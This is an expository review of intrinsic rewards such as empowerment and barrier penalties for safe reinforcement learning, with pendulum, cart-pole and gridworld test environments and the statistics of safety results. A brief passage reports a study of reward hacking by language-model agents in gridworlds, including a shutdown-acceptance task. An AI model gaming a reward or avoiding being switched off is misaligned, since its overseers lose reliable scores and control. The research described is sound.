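# Intrinsic rewards for safe agent behaviour and their tests in simple environments

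## Rewards for safety and the quantities they are built from

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The learner, called the agent, acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the outcome, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores well. A robot arm can learn to pick up a part this way, and a motorised cart can learn to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Neither can learn without trying movements that fail, and on a real machine some failures cause damage or injury, such as when the arm swings into a table or a person. Dawood's *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning From MPC-Guidance to Learned Regulators* lists this danger to the robot and its surroundings as one of three barriers to using reinforcement learning in robotics, along with unstable learning when rewards are rare and the large amount of practice that training takes.

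One approach is to add a second reward to the one the agent gets for its job, calculated so that risky behaviour scores badly. Empowerment is high where the agent's actions still make a large difference to what happens next. Predictive information is high when sensor readings vary a lot but each one helps to predict the next. A barrier penalty grows as the agent nears a boundary set by the designer.

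### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution of starting states. For the pole on its cart, the state consists of the cart's position and speed together with the pole's angle and rate of turn, and the action is a push to the left or right. At each time step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$, lands in state $s_{t+1}$ and receives reward $r_t$. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

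$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much a future crash affects an agent's choices now. A crash 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one when $\gamma = 0.99$, but for almost nothing when $\gamma = 0.9$. A large enough penalty can make up for the discount. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) make this point about delayed rewards in general in *Viability of Future Actions*.

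The task reward, also called the extrinsic or external reward, is given for doing the assigned job, and an expert normally writes it for that job. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own states, sensor readings and actions, without reference to success at the task. Aubret and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who does mathematics homework out of interest and a classmate who does it for the grade. Their survey treats intrinsic rewards mainly as an aid to exploration and to learning skills, for instance in a video game that gives points only after a long run of correct moves. Keeping a robot safe is a different purpose, and success at exploration is not evidence that intrinsic rewards can serve it. Barrier penalties are only loosely intrinsic, since someone outside the agent has to set the boundary.

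To combine the two kinds, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a common recipe, a weighted average $r = \lambda r_{\text{int}} + (1-\lambda) r_{\text{ext}}$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Dividing every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so for any $\lambda$ below 1 the recipe amounts to the task reward plus a weighted extra term. With several extra terms it becomes

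$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \beta_i r_i$$

where each weight $\beta_i$ sets how much its term counts against the task, and a penalty enters as a negative $r_i$. For a single term, $\beta = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so that $\lambda = 0.2$ corresponds to a weight of 0.25.

### Information in bits

Empowerment and predictive information are both kinds of mutual information, which in turn rests on entropy. The entropy of an uncertain quantity $X$ is the average number of bits it takes to find out its value:

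$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. The conditional entropy $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who already knows $Y$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

It is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and it is symmetric, so $Y$ provides as much information about $X$ as $X$ does about $Y$.

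Suppose a robot gripper has four commands, up, down, left and right, and the agent picks each with equal probability. In free space, each command moves the gripper to a different place. Its next position has an entropy of 2 bits for an observer who does not know the command and 0 bits for one who does, so the mutual information between command and position is 2 bits. If the joints are so loose that the gripper lands in one of the four places at random, whatever the command, the position still has an entropy of 2 bits. But the agent no longer controls where the gripper lands, so knowing the command does not reduce the entropy and the mutual information is 0.

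Suppose next that the joints are sound but the gripper has jammed in the corner of a bin, where three of the commands do nothing and only "up" frees it. If the agent still picks all four equally often, the gripper stays put three times in four and the mutual information is about 0.81 bits. An agent that picked "up" half the time would reach 1 bit, and no other way of choosing does better. This maximum over all ways of choosing the input is the channel capacity:

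$$C(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is the action taken in state $s$ and $S'$ is the state that follows. Channel capacity comes from communication engineering, where it measures the most information a noisy line can carry. According to Aubret and colleagues, Klyubin and colleagues applied it to agents in 2005, treating the action as the signal sent and the next observation as the signal received. The capacity of the channel between them is the agent's empowerment. The gripper therefore has an empowerment of 2 bits in free space, 1 bit in the corner and 0 bits with loose joints. One-step predictive information is the mutual information between two successive sensor readings, $I(O_t; O_{t+1})$, without the maximum.

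Neither quantity contains a term for harm. The gripper in free space can reach four places and scores 2 bits whether or not somebody's hand is in one of them.

### What "safe" means

Most papers count violations. The tester declares certain states unsafe, such as contact between arm and table, and a safe agent enters them rarely or never. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a method tested on a humanoid robot, describes the unsafe states by a harm function $h(s)$ that is positive inside them and larger for worse violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on an expected quantity, limits on a probability, and limits that hold in every state. A robot that collides once in a thousand runs may satisfy a limit on the average number of collisions and still break a rule that allows none.

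A state can also be free of violations when failure is already unavoidable. For example, a pole that has not yet fallen may lean too far for the cart's motor to save it. Massiani and colleagues call the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever the viability kernel. The ability to recover depends on staying inside this set, preferably with some margin. Their work builds on that of Heim and Badri-Spröwitz, who measure this margin by the number of actions in a state that keep the system viable. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) instead measures the discounted probability that the agent can return to its starting states under a separate recovery policy. This probability depends on the recovery policy as well as the state, so a poor policy makes a harmless state look dangerous.

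Other work addresses irreversible actions, whether or not anyone has forbidden them. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses reversibility as a proxy for unwritten safety rules. Its algorithm uses a simulator to plan a way back to an earlier state of the same run. If it cannot confirm that a planned action is reversible, it ends the run and resets the training environment.

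These properties often occur together, but not always. A robot arm that enters a forbidden zone and then withdraws has committed a violation that it could fully reverse, while gluing two parts together is irreversible but may be the arm's assigned task. A lower collision rate therefore does not show that an agent has become better at recovering, and an agent that can always return to an earlier state may still collide with things.

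### Rewards, constraints and filters

A designer who has settled on a meaning of "safe" still has to choose how to enforce it. The simplest way is a penalty in the reward, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$r_\beta(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta \max\{h(s), 0\}$$

Such a penalty expresses a preference, and the agent may trade it away. If a shortcut through a forbidden region gains 5 points of task reward and costs 3 points of penalty, the best policy takes the shortcut. A constraint rules the trade out: the agent maximises its task return only over policies whose worst harm along the way never rises above zero. A safety filter leaves the reward alone and changes the action. When the task policy puts forward an action $a_{\text{nom}}$, the filter carries out the nearest admissible one:

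$$F(s, a_{\text{nom}}) = \arg\min_{a} \|a - a_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(s,a) \le 0$$

An action is admissible when the value of the function $B$ is zero or less. If a policy picks a dangerous action, a working filter prevents the robot from carrying it out, whereas a penalty lowers the robot's score only after it has done so.

A penalty can sometimes do the job of a constraint. Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier result that a large enough finite penalty outweighs any gain from a violation, so that the best policy for the penalised problem is also the best policy under the constraint. *CSPO* (2026) states that a smooth penalty, such as a quadratic one, typically matches the constraint exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity, and that a finite coefficient suffices only for certain non-smooth penalties under further conditions. In practice, large coefficients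 can make the learning updates noisier and the agent overcautious. The two positions are compatible, because the result that Massiani and colleagues cite concerns a particular penalty, a discounted sum of costs. They also show that the result no longer holds when an algorithm adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random, as many do. With that bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly, although above a finite threshold the most likely action in each state does match.

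Little of this carries over to empowerment. The equivalence needs a cost that is positive exactly when the policy can end in failure. Low empowerment does not meet this condition, because the jammed gripper has low empowerment but may be harmless, while a gripper moving freely among people has high empowerment. Increasing the weight on empowerment makes the agent favour empowerment more strongly but does not forbid collisions. The result also describes the best policy after learning is over. An agent that learns about a penalty only from experience has to incur it first, so violations still occur during training.

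Zhang and colleagues learn their filter from data and caution that it gives a practical estimate of safety without a formal certificate. A strict filter cannot select an action when every action is inadmissible, so in that case theirs moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. *REVERSAL-BENCH* describes a filter for recoverability. The agent follows its task policy while the estimated chance of return stays above a threshold, and the filter substitutes the most recoverable action when the chance falls below it.

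Many systems mix the approaches, which makes the terms hard to apply consistently. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the filter itself with rewards. The filter loses a fixed amount for each violation and a further amount that grows with the square of its correction to the original command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) discusses the opposite arrangement, in which the task policy receives a penalty whenever the filter corrects an action, so that it learns to propose actions that need no correction.

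### A proposal that puts the three rewards side by side

*Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Anže Rifel, 2025) proposes testing empowerment, predictive information and barrier penalties in one series of experiments. It is a conference abstract of about a page that describes the planned work and expected results but reports no findings.

In the abstract, Rifel asks which intrinsic rewards capture recoverability, robustness to disturbances and the avoidance of irreversible transitions, and how the weight on these rewards relative to the task reward changes the agent's caution. Rifel hypothesises that training should begin with high intrinsic penalties, which steer the agent away from dangerous regions, and then relax them once the agent has basic safe skills, so that it can refine its work on the task. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman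 Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, had already proposed a related hypothesis, that adding empowerment to a task reward can guide agents to good solutions early in learning. Rifel also claims that serious failures will become rarer.

The plan has two phases. The preliminary phase uses an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing task, and plots learning curves under different weightings of the three rewards. The agent's empowerment is estimated from a variational bound, a method that trains a model to approximate mutual information where exact calculation is impractical. The later phase moves to a robot that picks up objects and places them in a workspace with no-go zones. Rifel proposes to vary the weights systematically in this phase and to measure collision rates, task success, the number of samples until learning settles, and "recovery occurrences" (retreats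 from states in which the robot has little control). This would be a considerable step up from most earlier work on empowerment, which, as Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, stayed with tabular settings, in which a program can list every state.

Rifel expects that penalising moves into low-empowerment states will reduce violations significantly, and that the three rewards together will give smoother and more robust trajectories than any one alone. Rifel also expects higher weights to make learning safer but slower, and lower weights to improve task performance at greater risk. The expected slowdown seems to conflict with the hypothesis that high early penalties speed up learning. Both could be true if the speedup comes from relaxing the penalties later, but testing this would require comparing constant weights with falling ones.

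Some of the measures also fit the questions better than others. Collisions are violations, and the sample count measures learning speed. The number of recoveries is ambiguous, because a robot that often retreats from low-control states has also often entered them. None of the measures records irreversible steps, although Rifel's questions include them.

The abstract proposes to use information measures as "runtime safety filters", but the method it describes subtracts penalties from the reward during training. No component checks an action and replaces it before the robot moves. Even if the experiments all turned out as expected, they would be evidence about reward penalties and would leave open how well empowerment works as a filter.

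Rifel gave the talk in Ljubljana on 14 June 2025, according to the schedule of MEi:CogSci (2025), the student conference of a Central European master's programme in cognitive science. Under the next year's rules, fellow students review the abstracts with faculty supervision (MEi:CogSci, 2026), a lighter check than a specialist journal would apply. No results from the project had been found by October 2026. The conference's schedule of talks for June 2026 and its *Poster Session Assignment* list no follow-up by Rifel. This is weak evidence about the project, since the 2026 rules reserve talks for second-year students and Rifel may have graduated.

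## The simple test environments and what they can measure

Rifel planned to start with an inverted pendulum, as did much of the earlier work on intrinsic rewards. The usual test systems are simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart, a ball in a box and small mazes. They have so few variables that a researcher can often see or calculate what a good policy should do.

A pendulum's state consists of two numbers, an angle and a speed, so a chart with one number on each axis can show the value of a reward in every state. With 100 divisions per axis, the chart has 10,000 cells. The cart-pole's state has four numbers, which would require 100 million cells at the same resolution, and no flat chart can show all four together. For a small grid, a program can list every state and compute the best policy exactly, so researchers can check a learned policy against it.

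### The pendulum

The pendulum turns on a motorised pivot, and the task is to swing it up and balance it. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, use the equation of motion

$$\ddot{\theta} = \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta + u$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ the length and $u$ the angular acceleration that the motor supplies. The sine term has the same sign as $\theta$, so gravity pushes a leaning pendulum further from upright. With the motor off, a small lean in a 1 m pendulum doubles in about 0.4 seconds. The equation describes a weight on a massless rod. For a uniform rod of mass $m$, the first constant becomes $3g/2l$, and a motor torque $\tau$ contributes $u = 3\tau/ml^2$.

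A common version of the pendulum task comes from Gym, OpenAI's library of learning environments. Fivel, Rudman and Cohen (2025) list its settings in *Control-Optimized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Artificially Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. The agent chooses a torque between −2 and 2 newton metres, and the speed stays within 8 radians per second. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds and gives a reward of $-(\theta^2 + 0.1\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\tau^2)$, which ranges from −16.27 to 0. Each episode, or run from reset to reset, ends after 200 steps regardless of how the pendulum has moved.

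The task is hard because the motor's torque is limited to 2 newton metres, while holding a uniform rod of 1 kg and 1 m level takes about 4.9 newton metres. The motor cannot lift the rod directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy.

### The cart-pole

For a pole hinged to a cart on a track, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, give the equations of motion without friction:

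$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - \cos\theta\,\dfrac{F + m_p l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{m_c+m_p}}{l\left(\dfrac{4}{3} - \dfrac{m_p\cos^2\theta}{m_c+m_p}\right)}, \qquad (m_c+m_p)\,\ddot x = F - m_p l\,\ddot\theta\cos\theta + m_p l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta$$

Here $x$ is the cart's position, $F$ the force applied to the cart, $m_c$ and $m_p$ the masses of the cart and pole, and $l$ half the pole's length. $F$ has a minus sign in the equation for the angle because pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans brings the pole back up. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses the usual values of $m_c = 1$ kg, $m_p = 0.1$ kg and $l = 0.5$ m.

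In Gym's version, the agent pushes the cart left or right with 10 newtons every 0.02 seconds and earns 1 point for each step in which the pole stays up. The episode ends in failure if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 m from the centre. Otherwise it ends after 500 steps, or 10 seconds. The 12-degree limit is a convention. By the equation above, a push of only about 2.3 newtons keeps a motionless pole at 12 degrees from falling, so an episode can end in failure when the motor could still easily bring the pole upright.

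A harder variant, the swing-up, rewards the agent only when the pole is near vertical. In *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013) give $2-|x|$ points per step only while the pole is within 5 degrees of upright, over 2,000 steps (20 seconds). They chose the task partly because it conflicts with their intrinsic reward, predictive information, which requires varied sensor readings, while a balanced pole keeps the readings nearly constant.

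### A ball, a grid and a maze with two routes

A ball in a box moves in two dimensions until a wall stops it, and no state counts as failure. Zhao and colleagues use this environment to check estimates of empowerment, which should peak in the centre, where the ball has the most freedom.

In a grid world, an agent moves between cells instead of moving continuously. The best-known set for safety is *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017). Its grids have at most 10 by 10 cells, and the agent moves left, right, up or down, or stays put if a wall blocks it. In the tasks with a goal, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Episodes last at most 100 steps.

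One task puts the agent on an island, where stepping into the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. Another tests irreversibility by blocking the direct path to the goal with a box that the agent can push but not pull. Pushing the box downward leaves it stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still move it back. With 100 cells and one box, there are at most 9,900 arrangements of agent and box, so a program can check exactly which pushes are reversible.

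Zhao and colleagues also built a maze, a 20 by 20 box divided by a thick wall with two tunnels. A ball of radius 1 moves up to 0.5 units along each axis per step. The middle tunnel is closer to the goal but narrower. It is 10 units long, so crossing it takes at least 20 steps, and an agent halfway through that looks five steps ahead cannot get out in those steps. The episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. Touching a wall only pushes the ball back, so the maze measures a preference for the wider tunnel and does not record violations.

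### What a designer has to add

The plain pendulum has no failure states. If it drops, the motor can swing it up again, so a safety test has no failures to count. A designer has to declare some states unsafe, for example every angle below the horizontal. Some of the remaining states then lie outside the viability kernel, because no policy that starts in them can avoid failure.

For the pendulum the boundary of the kernel follows from the equation of motion. Gravity exerts a torque of about $4.9\sin\theta$ newton metres on the 1 kg rod, so a motor limited to 2 can save a motionless rod only if it leans less than about 24 degrees. If the rod is moving away from upright, the motor has to stop it before that angle, $\theta^* = 0.42$ radians. The highest speed $v$ at which the rod can pass through upright and still be saved satisfies

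$$\frac{v^2}{2} = \int_0^{\theta^*}\left(\frac{3\tau_{\max}}{ml^2} - \frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta\right)d\theta$$

which gives about 1.6 radians per second. The environment allows speeds of up to 8, so a rod can be exactly upright and already past saving. A tester who knows the boundary can separate mistakes of the policy from starting states that no policy could have survived.

Ending the cart-pole episode at the failure state gives the agent a hidden safety signal. The agent earns 1 point per step, so it loses all later points if the pole falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, balancing forever earns a discounted total of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. An agent that learns from the task reward alone already learns to avoid falling, so an experiment has to show that an intrinsic reward improves on this. Empowerment complicates the comparison because it is never negative. Adding it increases the reward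 for each step the agent survives, so it would discourage falls even if it were the same in every state. A constant bonus of the same average size would be a suitable control.

When rewards are negative, an agent can benefit from ending the episode early. In the pendulum environment, the agent loses about 9.9 points per step while the pendulum hangs motionless. If the episode ended whenever the rod dropped below the horizontal, an agent that had not yet learned to balance it could lose fewer points by letting it fall quickly.

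The alternative is to let the episode continue and record the violation separately. Fivel and colleagues did something close to this for the cart's position. They gave no reward while the cart was more than 0.1 m from the centre but did not end the episode. At one point in training the agent kept the pole up for all 4,000 steps yet earned only about 240 points, so measuring survival alone would not have revealed the problem with the cart's position.

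Results also depend on whether the agent can see the danger. In the island task, the agent receives its distance from the nearest water at every step. A barrier penalty needs this kind of information, but empowerment is supposed to work without it. If a barrier penalty leads to fewer violations than empowerment, part of its advantage may come from information about where the boundary is.

Papers that use the same system often declare different states unsafe, so a violation rate on the cart-pole, for example, means little without the safety limit used to measure it. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* requires the cart to stay within 2.4 m of the centre, while *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows it only 0.2 m. *Fuz-RL* (2026) instead limits the pole's angle to 0.2 radians, about 11.5 degrees, while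 outside forces disturb the cart.

Finally, the task has to give the agent some reason to be unsafe. If the fastest route is also the safest, an agent with no regard for safety will get a perfect score. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced the Safety Gym suite, therefore also tested ordinary learning algorithms on its tasks, to confirm that an agent could do them well without doing them safely.

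### Which failures to count

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the finished policy's task performance, its violations, and the average rate of violations over all of training. The last two measures can rank methods differently. Suppose one method causes 5,000 collisions during training and none afterwards, while another causes 50 during training and then one in every 200 runs. The first is better if all the training happens in simulation, but on a physical robot it might wreck the machine before training finished.

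An average over training also doesn't show when the violations happened. Many early violations can give the same average as a steady rate throughout training, but only the steady rate suggests that the final policy is still unsafe. Plotting violations against training time shows the difference. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, does this for three versions of PPO, a common learning algorithm: PPO alone, with a safety cost in the reward, and with a safety layer. Papers also need to state the unit, since a robot that stays in a forbidden zone for 50 steps has committed one violation or 50, depending on how violations are counted.

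Rifel's planned count of recoveries needs a denominator. A tester can start each policy from the same set of risky but recoverable states and report the share from which it returns to safety. For the pendulum, the tester can use the boundary at 24 degrees and 1.6 radians per second to choose those states.

Safety figures also need to appear next to task success, because a robot can avoid collisions by never moving. Leike and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing is safe in their environments, although it may score worse than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Time taken measures how much caution slows the agent, but averaging only successful runs makes a method look fast if it fails on all the slow cases. Counting failed runs at the full time limit avoids this.

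The number of samples to convergence is the number of steps before performance reaches a chosen level and stays there. An agent that learns faster may have fewer accidents in training simply because it spends less time performing poorly, and its final policy may be no safer than that of an agent that learns more slowly.

### How many runs are enough

Every training run depends partly on chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the neural network's initial settings, the starting states and the exploratory actions. Two runs of the same method with different seeds can therefore produce a good policy and a useless one. Testing one policy a thousand times gives a precise estimate of that policy's performance, but it is weak evidence of how well the method would do in another run.

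If a method yielded a dangerous policy in one training run out of five, three runs would produce no dangerous policy about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$), and ten runs would produce none about 11% of the time. The number of runs varies widely between studies. Zahedi and colleagues repeated each cart-pole experiment 100 times from a fixed list of seeds, while Zhao and colleagues used 10 seeds to measure the stability of their empowerment estimates.

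Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 seeds and then removed the worst 25% of runs, because one of their algorithms was unstable. This shows more clearly what the algorithm does when training works. But it would make the results a badly misleading measure of safety, because if a method failed disastrously in four of its 20 runs, removing the worst runs would hide all four failures.

A perfect record also proves less than it seems to. If the true chance of a violation is $p$ per trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

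$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

A method with no violations in 100 trials could still have a violation rate of up to about 3%. In general, the upper bound after $n$ trials without a violation is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such trials. Small differences between methods are just as hard to establish. If one method has no violations in 100 trials and another has three, the two may be equally safe. With equal rates, three violations would all occur in the second method's trials about 12% of the time.

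These figures assume independent trials. If a tester trains five policies and runs each one 20 times, there are 100 trials but only five training runs. In the extreme case where each policy either always succeeds or always fails, five policies with no failures still leave an upper bound of about 45% on the method's failure rate.

### Suites built for testing safety

Several groups have published environments that include the missing parts.

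| Suite | Systems | Safety record, apart from the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) | Grids of up to 10 by 10 cells | A performance score that the agent never sees; distance to water in the island task |
| Safety Gym (2019) | Wheeled and four-legged robots among obstacles | A cost for each kind of unsafe contact or entry |
| safe-control-gym (2021) | Cart-pole; drones that move in one or two dimensions | The value of every constraint at every step |
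| Safety-Gymnasium (2023) | Safety Gym's robots plus others, including teams | Costs for contacts, entries and excessive speed |

The Gridworlds have a visible reward that the agent learns from and a hidden score that also reflects what the designer wanted. In the box task, the hidden score subtracts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for one in a corner. Leike and colleagues regard the grids as minimal checks. They consider an algorithm that fails there unlikely to be safe in a harder setting, but passing does not guarantee safety.

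OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was meant to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints during training. Its 18 main environments rearrange the obstacles at the start of every episode, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a path. Ray and colleagues kept costs separate from rewards because a designer cannot know in advance which penalty weight will produce a given level of safety. They also rejected reversibility as a general definition of safety, so the suite's costs record hazards, and a researcher who wants to measure recoveries has to add that.

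Safety Gym depended on a software package that was no longer supported after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym in *Safety-Gymnasium*. Some of the new suite's tasks have obstacles such as fragile vases, moving objects and unsafe zones, while others reward a robot for running fast but penalise it for exceeding a speed limit. *HASARD* (2025), a newer benchmark for agents that work from camera images, criticises the suite's vision tasks for making control harder while using little of the physics simulation.

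Safe-control-gym is the closest match to the pendulum and cart-pole experiments. It provides the equations of motion to methods that can use them and tests each constraint in the form $c(x,u) \le 0$, where $x$ is the whole state and $u$ the action. It can also vary the masses and lengths, add noise to the sensors and push the system from outside. Yuan and colleagues designed these disturbances to imitate the imperfections of real machines. Researchers can also use them to test whether a policy keeps any margin for error.

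All of these environments except the original Safety Gym appear in work from 2026. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* uses both safe-control-gym and Safety-Gymnasium, and *Fuz-RL* uses safe-control-gym. The Gridworlds have also been used to test language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) presents the grids as text and reports the visible and hidden scores separately.

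One result shows why a score needs checking against behaviour. In a task that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a high hidden score of 41.27, but the transcripts showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

Researchers also change the rules. Çağatan and Zhao cut the episodes from 100 steps to 50. In the original whisky task, an agent that drinks the whisky gains 5 points and then acts mostly at random. The hidden score equals the visible score. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) subtracts the 5 points from the hidden score, so its results on that task are not directly comparable with those from 2017.

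## Empowerment as a measure of how much an agent can still do

Empowerment is the number of bits that an agent could pass to its own sensors through its actions. In a small grid, a researcher can check it by counting the cells the agent can reach. Estimating it for a pendulum takes some matrix algebra, and for a robot that learns from camera images it takes a trained neural network.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They were looking for a general guide that could help an organism survive in a world where one wrong action may be fatal and evolution provides too little feedback. The gripper in the earlier example chose a single action. In the 2005 definition, the agent may carry out any sequence of $n$ actions, $A^n = (A_t, \dots, A_{t+n-1})$, and the channel runs from that sequence to the sensor reading $S_{t+n}$ that follows the last action:

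$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s)$$

The number $n$ is the horizon. Effects count only if the agent can sense them. For example, turning a page with the left hand or with the right hand gives the same result for an agent that sees only the page, but different results for one that also feels its hands.

Empowerment is a maximum over all probability distributions over actions, but the agent does not have to act according to the distribution that attains it. As Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, that distribution is used only to score a state, and a separate rule determines the agent's behaviour. Under the simplest rule, which is greedy, the agent works out the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the state with the highest value. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward.

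### Counting reachable cells

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sensor reading. As with the gripper in free space, the mutual information then equals the entropy of the final reading, which is highest when all possible readings are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of readings that the agent can bring about in $n$ steps:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 |R_n(s)|$$

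For an agent that senses its position and can move left, right, up or down or stay put, the one-step values are:

| Position | Cells the agent can occupy next | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Dead end | 2 | 1 bit |
| Inescapable trap | 1 | 0 bits |

Because of the logarithm, losing an option lowers empowerment more when few are left. Blocking one side of an open cell lowers it by 0.32 bits, while closing the only exit from a dead end lowers it by 1 bit.

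*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), by the same three authors, maps empowerment across a maze of 10 by 10 cells. One-step values range from 1 to 2.32 bits, as in the table. Ten-step values range from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and an agent starting in the highest-valued cell can reach 85 of the 100 cells. The cells with the highest ten-step values are roughly those with the shortest average route to all the others, although the calculation includes no measure of distance.

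Their experiments with a box show that empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. In an open grid, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then control the box's position as well as its own. But if the agent cannot sense the box's position, a pushable box does not change its empowerment. A robot rewarded for empowerment would therefore tend to stay near movable objects that it can sense and ignore its effect on those it cannot, which is not obviously cautious behaviour.

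Death also needs special treatment. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a predator by assuming that all of an agent's actions have the same effect once it is dead, which makes its empowerment zero. Someone has to put this assumption into the model, or the agent has to learn it from failures. If a program recorded the reset after a crash as an ordinary transition, crashing would look like a quick way back to the starting position.

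Counting reachable places no longer works when actions sometimes fail. Suppose an agent can go left or right, but ends up on the wrong side 10% of the time. It can still reach two places, but its empowerment drops from 1 bit to about 0.53. The standard method for noisy cases is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with a distribution over action sequences and repeatedly shifts probability towards those whose outcomes differ most from the average outcome. In its basic form it considers every sequence, and five actions over ten steps give almost 9.8 million of them.

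### Continuous motion as a noisy channel

A pendulum has infinitely many states and torques, so no program can list them. Zhao and colleagues follow earlier work by Salge, Glackin and Polani and treat the system as a linear Gaussian channel:

$$O = G(s)\,A + \eta$$

Here $A$ lists the actions in a sequence, $O$ describes the state that follows, and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. Each entry of the matrix $G(s)$ gives the change in one part of $O$ per unit of one action. $O$ is linear in the actions, but $G(s)$ can depend on the starting state in any way, so the channel can represent a pendulum that responds differently at the top than at the bottom.

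A singular value decomposition splits $G$ into independent directions. A push of size 1 along direction $i$ moves the outcome by $\sigma_i$, the singular value for that direction. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the capacity is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i \le P} \ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \sigma_i^2\, p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the power that goes into direction $i$ and $P$ is the total power, meaning the total variance of the actions. The best division of power is

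$$p_i = \max\left(\mu - \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\ 0\right)$$

with $\mu$ set so that the powers add up to $P$. Engineers call this water-filling, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor, where the deepest parts fill first. Directions with a strong response receive power first, and a weak direction gets none until the total is large. (Zhao and colleagues print $\sigma_i$ where the standard formula has $\sigma_i^2$.)

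### Upright and hanging pendulums compared

Zhao and colleagues derive $G$ for a pendulum over three time steps of length $dt$, where each action is a kick that changes the speed. For a pendulum at rest, either upright ($\theta = 0$) or hanging ($\theta = \pi$), their formula becomes

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2\,dt & dt & 0 \\ 1 + \frac{g}{l}\,dt^2\cos\theta & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row gives the effect of the three kicks on the final angle, and the bottom row gives their effect on the final speed. The first kick has the most time to change the angle, while the last has none. Gravity appears only in the bottom left entry. After a kick, gravity pushes an upright pendulum further in the same direction and pulls a hanging one back. With $dt = 0.1$ seconds and $g/l = 10$, this entry is 1.1 for the upright pendulum and 0.9 for the hanging one.

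| | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Larger singular value | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Smaller singular value | 0.134 | 0.148 |
| Empowerment at total power 1 | 1.04 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Empowerment at total power 1,000 | 6.99 bits | 7.03 bits |

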